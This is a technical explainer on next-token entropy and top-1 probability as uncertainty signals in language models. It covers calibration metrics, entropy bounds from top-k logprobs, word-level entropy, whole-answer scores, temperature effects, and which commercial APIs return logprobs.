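# Next-token entropy and top-1 probability as signals of uncertainty in language models

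## The next-token distribution and the two numbers read from it

A large language model writes text one token, or small piece of text, at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and anyone who runs the model can, in principle, read those probabilities as it writes. Two numbers summarize them. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the options, and top-1 probability is the probability of the most likely option. Researchers and engineers use both as signs of uncertainty, for instance to flag answers that may be wrong or to find points where the text could have gone differently. Both take almost no extra computation, but they are harder to interpret because they describe only the choice of the next token. The probability may be spread out just because the model could word the same thing in several ways, and it may also be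 concentrated on a token that forms part of a false statement.

### From a context to a probability for every token

The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words, often with the neighbouring space attached. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. Most common English words are single tokens. Words in other languages break into more tokens. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German sentence of 12 words, including three in *Energieinhalt* ("energy content"). Since the model computes a new distribution for every token, a long word can contain one real choice followed by several steps that only finish the word.

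The text so far, or context, enters the model as a sequence of tokens. A neural network processes it and puts out one real number for each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. They may be negative, and only the differences between them matter. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results:

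p(v) = exp(u_v) / Σ_w exp(u_w)

Here u_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Every probability is positive, and they sum to 1.

Jurafsky and Martin work through an example with a vocabulary of four words and the context "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Their exponentials are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which sum to about 7.49, so the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A program then picks one token, either by always taking the most likely (greedy decoding) or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. It appends the chosen token to the context and runs the model again. In the textbook's example, the probabilities after "all" are 0.77 for "the", 0.17 for "your", 0.04 for "our" and 0.02 for "of". Many systems also divide the logits by a number, the sampling temperature,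 before they draw. The figures here assume a temperature of 1, which leaves the logits unchanged.

Software usually reports the natural logarithm of a probability, called the logprob, instead of the probability itself. Jurafsky and Martin explain that this avoids numerical underflow. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which soon becomes too small for a computer to represent. A text of 2,000 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 10^−602. Its logprob is the sum of its tokens' logprobs, about −1,386.

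### Entropy, top-1 probability and surprisal

The top-1 probability, also called maximum softmax probability, is the largest entry in the distribution: 0.44 in the four-word example. Next-token entropy takes in every entry:

H = −Σ_v p(v) ln p(v)

Entropy is the sum, over all tokens, of each token's probability times its negative logprob. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when all tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, and the maximum for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is about 11.5 nats. Some papers, including *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026), use base-2 logarithms, which give entropy in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so readers have to check the units before comparing entropies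 from different papers.

The exponential of the entropy is easier to picture than the entropy in nats. It gives an effective number of options, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same entropy. If the entropy is in bits, 2 raised to the power of the entropy gives the same number. For a whole text, some researchers take the exponential of the average entropy per token and call it the branching factor. Perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts a text, is instead the exponential of minus the average logprob of the tokens that actually occur.

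The table sets two invented distributions beside the two steps of the textbook example, as if the tokens listed were the whole vocabulary.

| Distribution | Top-1 probability | Entropy (nats) | Effective options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 1.2 |
| 0.30, 0.20, 0.20, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.30 | 1.57 | 4.8 |
| After "So long and thanks for" | 0.44 | 1.21 | 3.4 |
| After "So long and thanks for all" | 0.77 | 0.71 | 2.0 |

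In the distribution whose most likely token has probability 0.97, that token contributes only 0.97 × 0.03 ≈ 0.03 nats to the entropy. Each of the other three tokens contributes 0.01 × 4.61 ≈ 0.05 nats, so more than four fifths of the entropy comes from tokens that together hold 3% of the probability. In the five-token distribution, the probabilities are nearly equal, so the entropy of 1.57 nats is just below the maximum for five options, 1.61.

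Surprisal, which is easy to confuse with entropy, is minus the logprob of the token that the model actually produced or read in someone else's text. In the distribution headed by 0.97, the most likely token has a surprisal of 0.03 nats, and each of the others has a surprisal of 4.61 nats. The entropy is 0.17 nats whichever token follows, because it is calculated from the whole distribution, which is set before any token appears.

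Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, represent generation as a tree. Each node is a text so far, and each edge leaving it carries the probability of one next token. Entropy summarises all the edges leaving a node, while surprisal concerns only the edge to the token that comes next in the text. *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (2023) defines entropy as the expected value of surprisal. In the example, 97% of draws have a surprisal of 0.03 and 3% have a surprisal of 4.61, so the entropy is their weighted average, 0.17. Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, warned against confusing the two, because information in the technical sense applies to "the situation as a whole" and not to individual messages.

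Human readers can slow down in response to an improbable word (surprisal) or in advance, because many words could come next (entropy). *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times* (2022) compared the two on four sets of reading times, two from eye-tracking and two from self-paced reading. Entropy helped to predict how long people spent on a word even after accounting for surprisal, and was sometimes the better predictor. Delays that spilled over onto later words generally followed surprisal alone. In language models, entropy and surprisal differ most when a model processes text it did not write. High surprisal at a low-entropy position then means that the model concentrated its probability on one continuation and the writer chose another.

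Each of these measures describes one position or one token, and an answer may have hundreds, so the values have to be combined. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) computes six summaries of a response: the highest entropy at any position, the mean entropy, the mean entropy over the first 20 tokens, the lowest top-1 probability, the mean gap between the two most likely tokens, and the mean surprisal of the tokens produced. The choice of summary can matter a good deal. If 99 positions in a 100-token answer have the distribution whose top probability is 0.97 and one has the five-token distribution, the mean entropy is 0.18 nats, almost the same as without the uncertain position, while the highest entropy is 1.57 nats.

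### Why the readings are cheap

To generate each token, a language model must run its network once over the context. This run, called a forward pass, already yields the full next-token distribution. Finding the largest entry for the top-1 probability, or summing over the vocabulary for the entropy, adds very little work and requires no second sample, second model or further training.

In *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) separate single-pass signals, including entropy and top-1 probability, from multi-pass signals, which require repeated runs with some randomness in the network (five per token position in their tests). They tested both kinds on code generation, in a system that checks a program as it is written and, after a failure, backtracks to an earlier point and tries again. When error messages did not reliably locate the fault, the system went back to the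 statement with the highest uncertainty. Token entropy and average surprisal, both single-pass signals, gave the best overall trend among the eight signals tested, even though the multi-pass signals used more computation. However, most of the improvement came from backtracking based on error feedback, and the uncertainty signal added a smaller gain.

### From Shannon's guessing game to language models

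Both numbers have a precedent in Claude Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, in which he studied how predictable English is by having a person guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter. After each mistake, the person was told the correct letter. The person guessed 89 of 129 letters and spaces correctly, or 69%. The mistakes clustered at the beginnings of words and syllables, where, in Shannon's words, "the line of thought has more possibility of branching out". Positions where a language model's next-token entropy is high are analogous to these.

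In a longer version, the subject kept guessing until each letter was right, and Shannon recorded how many guesses it took. With no preceding letters, the best first guess is a space, which is correct about 18% of the time. With 100 preceding letters, the first guess was right in 80 of 100 cases. For an ideal predictor, this success rate equals the average top-1 probability.

Shannon then used the guess counts to bound the entropy of English. Rewriting a text as a list of guess counts loses no information, because an identical twin of the subject, guessing in the same way, could recover the text from the list. The entropy per letter therefore cannot exceed the entropy of the guess counts, which gives an upper bound. With a lower bound from a separate argument, he put the entropy of English, given 100 letters of context, between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. That corresponds to between 1.5 and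 2.5 effective options, compared with 27 options, or 4.75 bits, if all the symbols were equally likely.

Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) report in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* that Shannon's only subject was his wife. They repeated his experiment online with 683 people and 172,954 predictions, and estimated about 1.22 bits per character, which broadly supports his estimate. They got that figure by extrapolating to unlimited context; the lowest upper bound they measured directly was 1.41 bits, with 69 characters known.

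A language model supplies the probabilities directly, so guess counts are no longer needed. Shannon wanted to learn about English, but Ren and colleagues point out that an estimate computed with a model reflects the quality of the model as well as the complexity of the language. Next-token entropy is a property of one model's distribution in one context. A weaker model may spread its probability over many tokens where a stronger model would concentrate it on one, or where a person would find the continuation obvious.

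### Base models and post-trained models

Training begins with something close to Shannon's game. The network reads enormous amounts of text and predicts each next token. After each prediction, the training procedure computes a loss, which is the surprisal of the actual next token, or minus its logprob. The procedure adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. The result is a base model, which is trained only to predict text.

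This loss is a reason to take a base model's probabilities seriously, because it is lowest when they match the frequencies in the training text. Suppose that, in texts with a certain context, token A comes next 70% of the time and token B 30%. A model that gives A a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 nats, the lowest possible. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.95 it is 0.93, because the loss is very large whenever B comes next. How closely a real network's probabilities match the frequencies in text it has not seen has to be measured.

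Most models that people use have gone through further training. Jurafsky and Martin list three later stages: instruction tuning on examples of instructions and good responses; preference alignment, which pushes the model towards responses that people or other models preferred; and reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable answer, such as mathematics. A post-trained model is one that has gone through any of these stages.

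Instruction tuning uses the same next-token loss on different text, but training on rewards can change which distribution is best. With the same 70–30 split, suppose the model receives a reward of 1 for producing the correct token and 0 otherwise. If it produces A with probability q, its expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which rises until q reaches 1, so optimizing this reward alone favors q = 1 over q = 0.7. Real procedures often include a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, so the distribution need not collapse completely. Even so, a top-1 probability of 0.95 may arise for quite different reasons in a base model and in its post-trained version.

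### Measuring whether confidence matches correctness

A model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns match how often it is right. If it gives each of a set of answers a probability of 0.8, about 80% of them are correct. The simplest case is a multiple-choice test where the answer is a single letter, so the top-1 probability at that position can serve as the model's confidence.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. On five, its confidence is 0.9 and it gets four right. On the other five, its confidence is 0.6 and it gets two right. A reliability diagram groups answers with similar confidence into bins and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. For a perfectly calibrated model, every point lies on the diagonal. This model's points, (0.9, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4), are both below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident.

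Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Here the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2 and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15. The result can depend on where the bin boundaries are set.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and its outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. At 0.6, it is 0.16 for a right answer and 0.36 for a wrong one. The squared differences for the ten answers add up to 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225. Lower is better, and a confidence of 0.5 on every answer always gives a score of 0.25.

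AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on how a score orders the answers. It is the chance that the score ranks a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one, with ties counting as half. Six of the ten answers are right and four are wrong, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The wrong answer has lower confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and higher confidence in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. A score unrelated to correctness gets 0.5. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses AUROC to test how well entropy, surprisal and other signals pick out informative positions in a transcript. As a check, it also runs a random score and a set of shuffled labels through the same procedure. Both should get 0.5 if the procedure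 is sound.

A score can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Here are two invented models, each with two right answers and two wrong ones:

| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE (one bin) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.97, 0.96 | 0.475 | 0.47 | 1.0 |
| Model B | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Model A is right half the time but has an average confidence of 0.975, so its probabilities greatly overstate its accuracy. Yet a threshold between 0.97 and 0.98 separates all its right answers from its wrong ones. Model B is perfectly calibrated on these four answers, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which of them to check. Model B also has the better Brier score, because that score heavily penalises A's inflated confidence.

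AUROC depends only on the order of the values, so the inflation does not affect it. Torrielli and colleagues relied on this property when they replaced each signal by its rank before combining signals, which left each signal's AUROC unchanged. For the same reason, AUROC can be computed directly from entropy. ECE and the Brier score compare a probability with an outcome, so an entropy of 1.57 nats would first have to be converted into a probability of being right, using answers already known to be right or wrong.

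## Where entropy and top-1 probability disagree, and how they are computed

Top-1 probability depends on one entry of the distribution, while entropy depends on all of them, so two positions with the same top-1 probability can have very different entropies. If a model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.6, the other 0.4 may go to a single token or be spread over thousands, and the entropy is much higher in the second case.

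### The range of entropy for a given top-1 probability

To find the range, split the draw of a token into two stages. In the first stage, the top token either comes up, with probability p, or it doesn't. The entropy of this two-outcome draw is

h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

If the top token doesn't come up, a second draw picks one of the other V − 1 tokens, where V is the vocabulary size. Call the entropy of this second draw H_rest. It counts only for the fraction 1 − p of cases that reach it, so the total is

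H = h(p) + (1 − p) H_rest

H_rest is zero if one rival holds all the remaining probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln(V − 1), if all the other tokens are equally likely. For a top-1 probability of at least one half, this gives

h(p) ≤ H ≤ h(p) + (1 − p) ln(V − 1)

With p = 0.6 and a vocabulary of 100,000, entropy can lie anywhere from 0.67 to 5.28 nats.

| Top-1 probability | Lowest entropy (nats) | Highest entropy (nats) |
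|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.48 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 5.28 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 6.45 |

When p is below one half, the upper limit on entropy still holds, but the lower limit changes, because a single other token with all the remaining probability would itself be the top token. At p = 0.3, the lowest possible entropy is 1.31 nats, which occurs when three tokens have probability 0.3 and one has 0.1. A simpler lower limit of −ln p holds for every p, because no token has a lower surprisal than the top one.

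Real distributions rarely come near the upper limit, which requires 99,999 tokens to have equal probabilities. The ranges still overlap enough that ranking positions by entropy can give the opposite order from ranking them by top-1 probability. For example, a position with a top-1 probability of 0.9 and the rest spread widely over other tokens can have twice the entropy of an even choice between two tokens. The two measures disagree only slightly when the top-1 probability is close to 1, but can disagree substantially otherwise.

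Entropy does not determine top-1 probability either. A distribution over three equally likely tokens has an entropy of 1.10 nats, and so does one with a single token at 0.8 and twenty at 0.01, but their top-1 probabilities are 0.33 and 0.8. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a distribution with an entropy of 1.10 nats can have any top-1 probability from 0.33 to about 0.93.

### Which number suits which question

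Top-1 probability is the natural choice when only the most likely token will be used, as in greedy decoding or a multiple-choice test answered by letter. If the model is calibrated, one minus the top-1 probability is the chance of a wrong answer, regardless of how many wrong options share that probability. Entropy suits questions about how many continuations are plausible at a given point, such as how much the next token would vary across repeated samples.

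The two numbers belong to one family. Clark, Oh and Schuler (2025), in *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?*, use Rényi entropy, a generalization of Shannon's measure with an adjustable order α:

H_α = ln(Σ_v p(v)^α) / (1 − α)

At order 0, Rényi entropy is the logarithm of the number of tokens with nonzero probability. It approaches ordinary entropy as the order approaches 1, and −ln p for the top token as the order goes to infinity. Lower orders give unlikely tokens more weight. Three equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.10 nats at every order. The distribution whose top token has probability 0.8 has an entropy of 2.13 nats at order one half, 1.10 at order 1 and 0.22 at infinite order. Whether it is more or less uncertain than the three-way tie depends on how much weight unlikely tokens should get.

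The top-two gap, the difference between the two highest probabilities, measures how close the runner-up is, which neither entropy nor top-1 probability does. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.34 and two others have 0.33 each. The gap is 0.01, and a rise of 0.03 in one rival's logit would change the greedy choice. If instead 66 other tokens have 0.01 each, the gap is 0.33, and a rival's logit would have to rise by about 3.5. This second distribution has the more secure first choice even though its entropy is much higher, at 3.41 nats against 1.10. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* includes the top-two gap among its signals for a similar reason, since the gap can stay large while entropy is moderate.

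Varentropy is the variance of surprisal when tokens are drawn from the model's own distribution:

Σ_v p(v) (−ln p(v) − H)²

Entropy is the average surprisal, and varentropy measures how far individual tokens depart from that average. Its unit is the square of a nat.

| Distribution | Top-1 probability | Entropy | Top-two gap | Varentropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
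| 0.6, and 99,999 equal rivals | 0.60 | 5.28 | 0.60 | 34.1 |
| Three at one third | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8, and twenty at 0.01 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.79 | 3.07 |

Varentropy is high when a strong favorite is combined with many unlikely tokens. It is zero when all options are equally likely, however few there are, and it can never exceed about 0.44 for a choice between two tokens. These properties are hard to reconcile with Torrielli and colleagues' description of varentropy as elevated where the uncertainty is concentrated on few alternatives. Varentropy is thus most useful alongside entropy, where it distinguishes a tie among a few options from a favorite followed by many unlikely ones.

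### Computing entropy from all the logits, or from only a few

Someone who runs a model on their own hardware has every logit u_v and can compute entropy without taking the logarithm of each probability:

H = ln Z − Σ_v p(v) u_v, where Z = Σ_v exp(u_v)

In the four-word example from Jurafsky and Martin, ln Z is 2.01 and the probability-weighted average of the logits is 0.80, so the entropy is 1.21 nats, as before. Programs usually subtract the largest logit from every logit before exponentiating, which prevents overflow and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Dividing the logits by a sampling temperature changes the probabilities and the entropy, so it matters whether reported logprobs come from before or after that step.

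Commercial APIs often return only the logprobs of the k most likely tokens. These give the exact top-1 probability and, if k is at least 2, the exact gap between the top two tokens. Entropy and varentropy also depend on the missing tokens, but the returned values do put bounds on entropy.

Let A be the part of the entropy that comes from the returned tokens, −Σ p_i ln p_i, and let r be the probability left over. Entropy is highest if the V − k missing tokens share r equally:

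H ≤ A + r ln((V − k) / r)

For the lower limit, one could put all of r on a single missing token, which gives A − r ln r. But if r is larger than p_k, the smallest returned probability, that token would have been on the list. Every missing token has a probability of at most p_k and hence a surprisal of at least −ln p_k, which gives a second limit:

H ≥ A − r ln p_k

Both are valid, and the larger is better to use. When k is 1, they reduce to the limits already given for a known top-1 probability.

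Suppose an interface returns the five highest probabilities as 0.50, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. They contribute 1.15 nats to the entropy and leave r = 0.12 for the other tokens. Putting all of r on one token gives a lower limit of 1.41 nats. The lower limit based on p_k = 0.03 is 1.57 nats, which is the entropy if four more tokens have probability 0.03 each. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the upper limit is 2.79 nats. A common shortcut is to rescale the five probabilities so that they sum to 1, but this gives 1.18 nats, which is less than the entropy can be. Longer lists narrow the range mainly by reducing r. If 20 tokens cover 98% of the probability and the last of them has probability 0.001, the limits are only 0.17 nats apart.

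Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, use the p_k limit as an uncertainty score for whole answers. They generate ten answers to a question and keep the most probable ones. The algebra is the same as for tokens. They prefer the lower limit partly because rare outputs can inflate entropy out of proportion to their importance. A high lower limit also guarantees that the true entropy is high, though the true entropy can still be high when the limit is low.

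The choice of lower limit can matter a lot. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to make random choices, such as picking a book of the Bible, and compared the models' probabilities with those of a fair draw. Both interfaces returned the top 20 logprobs at the time, and the researchers assigned the leftover probability to one "other" token. They expected this to underestimate entropy slightly, as it does when 20 tokens cover nearly all the probability. The error can be much larger when they don't. If a model picked evenly among the 66 books, with a different token for each, its entropy would be 4.19 nats, but the "other" method would return 1.52. The p_k limit would return 4.19, because the 46 missing books are as likely as the twentieth. A low entropy from the "other" method is therefore weak evidence that a model chose unevenly on this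 prompt. It is much stronger evidence that GPT-4.1 gave a probability of about 0.4 to the book it named, compared with 0.015 in a fair draw.

### What commercial interfaces return in late 2026

Neither number is available for several leading commercial models. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, OpenAI's interface can, on request, return each token of the output text with its bytes, its logprob and a list of likely alternatives with their own logprobs. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, in a version from late November 2026, tells developers to remove the logprob settings whenever reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, is anything other than "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so they return no logprobs. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, so they can return logprobs, but only for requests in which the model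 does not reason first.

Anthropic has a compatibility layer that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. Its documentation page, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, lists both logprob settings as "Ignored" and the corresponding response field as "Always empty". The page also states that most unsupported settings produce no error. A program moved from OpenAI could therefore lose its uncertainty signal without any visible failure.

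Google has stopped returning logprobs for its newest Gemini models, according to posts on its developer forum. It once promoted the feature in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a guide for its Vertex AI platform that explains how to request between 1 and 20 alternatives per token. In the forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt reported that the feature worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. The reply was that logprobs "are no longer returned for 3.X models" and that this was intended. Another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, describes requests to preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro that had worked until that day but then failed with an error. These posts are less formal than the OpenAI and Anthropic documentation, but they agree with one another.

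Developers can still roughly estimate the distribution by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each first word appears, but this takes many requests instead of one.

### Words that span several tokens

Even a complete next-token distribution describes only the next token, and a word may need several. Suppose a model gives "re" a probability of 0.6 and the complete word "left" 0.4. After "re", it would continue with "turned" or "fused", each with probability 0.5. The first-token entropy is 0.67 nats, but the entropy over the three possible words, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, is 1.09 nats. Top-1 probability is misleading here too, because the most likely first token is "re", at 0.6, while the most likely word is "left", at 0.4.

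Word entropy equals first-token entropy plus the average entropy of the rest of the word once the first token is known. The second term can't be negative, so first-token entropy is never higher than word entropy. Computing word entropy exactly would require following every possible beginning through to the end of the word. Toney-Wails and Wails note that an interface doesn't supply this information if it returns alternatives only along the sequence the model generated.

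Clark and colleagues estimated word entropy by sampling. At each position in a text, they had GPT-2 small, an early language model, generate 512 possible next words, and they averaged the surprisals of those words. GPT-2's vocabulary puts the space between words at the start of the following token, so a word's end can be identified only when the next word begins. They therefore drew the first token of each word from the tokens that start with a space. After each token, they used the total probability of all tokens that start with a space as the probability that the word was complete.

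Word entropy was consistently higher than first-token entropy. The relative difference was larger for nouns and adjectives than for prepositions, probably because more nouns and adjectives take several tokens. First-token entropy therefore underestimates word entropy and also distorts comparisons between positions, so adding a constant would not correct it.

Clark and colleagues then tested which version better predicts how long people take to read each word. *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times* and *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* both used first-token entropy, so the answer matters for their results. The baseline model included word length, word frequency and the surprisal of the current and previous words. Clark and colleagues added one version of entropy at a time and measured how much the log likelihood of reading times improved on held-out data.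 They did this for ordinary entropy and for Rényi entropy of order one half, which earlier work had found to be a relatively strong predictor.

| Reading data | Entropy, first token | Entropy, word | Rényi, first token | Rényi, word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories (self-paced) | 29 | 72 | 60 | 272 |
| Brown (self-paced) | 1.4 | 7.9 | 1.5 | 13 |
| Six eye-tracking measures (range) | −0.2 to 3.6 | −0.4 to 1.1 | −0.4 to 0.3 | −0.5 to 9.3 |

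In self-paced reading, where people press a key to reveal each word, word entropy was clearly the better predictor. In eye-tracking, the differences were small and mixed. Ordinary word entropy did worse than first-token entropy on five of the six measures, while the Rényi version did better on five of six. Across all the data, the differences between first-token and word entropy were statistically significant (p < 0.01 for ordinary entropy and p < 0.001 for Rényi entropy). The evidence for word entropy therefore comes mostly from self-paced reading, and from a single model. The researchers note that a larger vocabulary, in which more words are single tokens, may reduce the distortion.

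### Scoring a whole answer

Scores for a whole answer, such as those in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, can disagree about which of two answers is more uncertain.

This example uses two invented answers of four tokens each, both produced by greedy decoding, with only two possible tokens at each position. In answer A, the top-1 probabilities are 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.50. This could happen with "It opened in 1932" if the model gives high probability to each word before the year, then splits its probability evenly between two years. In answer B, the top-1 probability is 0.85 at every position. In the table, G is the number of tokens in the answer, H_t is the entropy at position t, p_t1 and p_t2 are the two highest probabilities there, and y_t is the token produced. The early mean here covers only the first two tokens.

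| Score | Formula | Answer A | Answer B | More uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | (1/G) Σ H_t | 0.22 | 0.42 | B |
| Maximum entropy | max H_t | 0.69 | 0.42 | A |
| Early mean entropy | mean of H_t over the first tokens | 0.06 | 0.42 | B |
| Minimum top-1 probability | min p_t1 | 0.50 | 0.85 | A |
| Mean top-two gap | (1/G) Σ (p_t1 − p_t2) | 0.74 | 0.70 | B |
| Average logprob | (1/G) Σ ln p_t(y_t) | −0.18 | −0.16 | A |

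Three scores rank A as more uncertain, and three rank B as more uncertain. The maximum and minimum reflect the one uncertain position in A, which could be the only one that matters if the question is only about the year. The early mean doesn't include that position. Mean entropy and average logprob rank A and B differently even though both average over every token. Under greedy decoding, the average logprob is the average of ln p_t1, so it depends only on the top-1 probabilities, and the 0.50 in A lowers it sharply. Mean entropy also depends on the unlikely alternatives that B has at every step.

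Answer length also affects the scores. Nguyen and colleagues compare the average logprob with the total, which is the log probability of the whole answer. The total can only fall as an answer gets longer, so it tends to make long answers look uncertain. The average avoids this, but easily predicted tokens can raise it. If answer A continued with four more tokens at 0.99, its total would fall slightly, from −0.72 to −0.76, while its average would rise from −0.18 to −0.10. A would then look more certain than B by the average, although the model's probability for the year would be unchanged. The maximum entropy would remain 0.69, but this score also depends on length, since a longer answer has more positions where a high value can occur.

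## What sampling temperature does to the readings

Most systems divide the logits by a sampling temperature T before they draw a token, which makes the distribution at each position flatter or sharper. Some software reports logprobs from before the division and some from after it, so the same model can appear to have two different entropies. A higher T also makes the sampler pick unlikely tokens more often, which changes the context for every later prediction.

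### Rescaling the distribution at one position

Dividing every logit by the temperature T has the same effect as raising every probability to the power 1/T and then rescaling the results to sum to 1. For example, three tokens might have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, and squaring the probabilities gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing these by their sum, 0.46, gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At T = 2 the power is one half, and the same steps with square roots give 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

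| Temperature | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Effective options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 0.59 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.19 | 1.04 | 2.8 |

As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1 and entropy approaches zero. As T grows, the three tokens approach equal probability and entropy approaches its maximum, 1.10 nats. Changing T doesn't change which tokens are more probable than others, so greedy decoding would choose the same token from any of these distributions.

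Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, give a short proof that entropy at a fixed position never falls as temperature rises. It is easiest to follow with the inverse temperature β = 1/T. The entropy of the rescaled distribution is

H = ln Z − β E[u], where Z = Σ_v exp(β u_v)

and E[u] is the average logit when tokens come from the rescaled distribution. The derivative of ln Z with respect to β is E[u], and the derivative of E[u] is the variance of the logits, Var(u). When one differentiates H, the two E[u] terms cancel and only −β Var(u) remains. In terms of temperature, this is

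dH/dT = Var(u) / T³

A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only when all the logits are equal, so entropy strictly rises with T in every other case.

At T = 1 this variance is the varentropy, because a token's surprisal is a constant minus its logit. Varentropy is therefore the rate at which entropy changes with temperature at this temperature. For the three-token example it is 0.32, and raising T from 1 to 1.1 adds about 0.03 nats to the entropy.

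Mattei and Loureiro also show that the result doesn't depend on using Shannon entropy. For any k, the combined probability of the k most likely tokens never increases as T rises. In the example, the combined probability of the top two tokens is 0.98 at T = 0.5, 0.90 at T = 1 and 0.81 at T = 2. Top-1 probability therefore never rises with temperature, and Rényi entropy of any order never falls.

Another of their results explains why temperature is a natural way to adjust entropy. Suppose someone wants a distribution with a particular entropy that departs as little as possible from the model's own, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, defines the departure. If the model has a single most likely token, the answer is always the model's distribution at some temperature. One of their examples starts from probabilities of 0.9, 0.09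 and 0.01, with an entropy of 0.36 nats. The closest distribution with an entropy of 0.9 nats is the one at a temperature of about 2.7. (Engineers also use this rescaling to repair calibration, with a fitted temperature.)

Temperature never changes how tokens rank by probability at one position, but it can change how positions rank by uncertainty. For example, the three-way tie and the distribution with one token at 0.8 and twenty at 0.01 each have the same entropy only at T = 1.

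| Temperature | Tie: top-1 | Tie: entropy | Favorite: top-1 | Favorite: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.31 | 2.69 |

The tie has a varentropy of zero, so it doesn't change with temperature. The other position looks almost certain at T = 0.5, but at T = 2 it looks much more uncertain than the tie by entropy and slightly more by top-1 probability. Changing the temperature can therefore also change AUROC, by reordering the positions or answers it compares. A threshold set on rescaled values at one temperature may flag quite different positions at another.

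### Raw and processed logprobs

Rescaling affects a reported logprob only if the software computes the logprob after dividing the logits by the temperature. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, can report logprobs from before or after this step. Its default mode, `raw_logprobs`, uses the model's original logits. The program then removes any tokens the user has ruled out, applies user-specified biases, and, if the user has asked for penalties, lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Next, it divides the logits by the temperature. Finally, it applies truncation rules that discard unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the most likely tokens up to a chosen total probability. The alternative mode, `processed_logprobs`, returns the logprobs after all these steps.

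Suppose a user samples from the three-token example at T = 0.5 with top-p set to 0.9. After rescaling, the first two tokens have a combined probability of 0.98, so top-p truncation discards the third.

| Source of the logprobs | Top-1 probability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logits | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| After temperature | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| After temperature and top-p | 0.80 | 0.50 |

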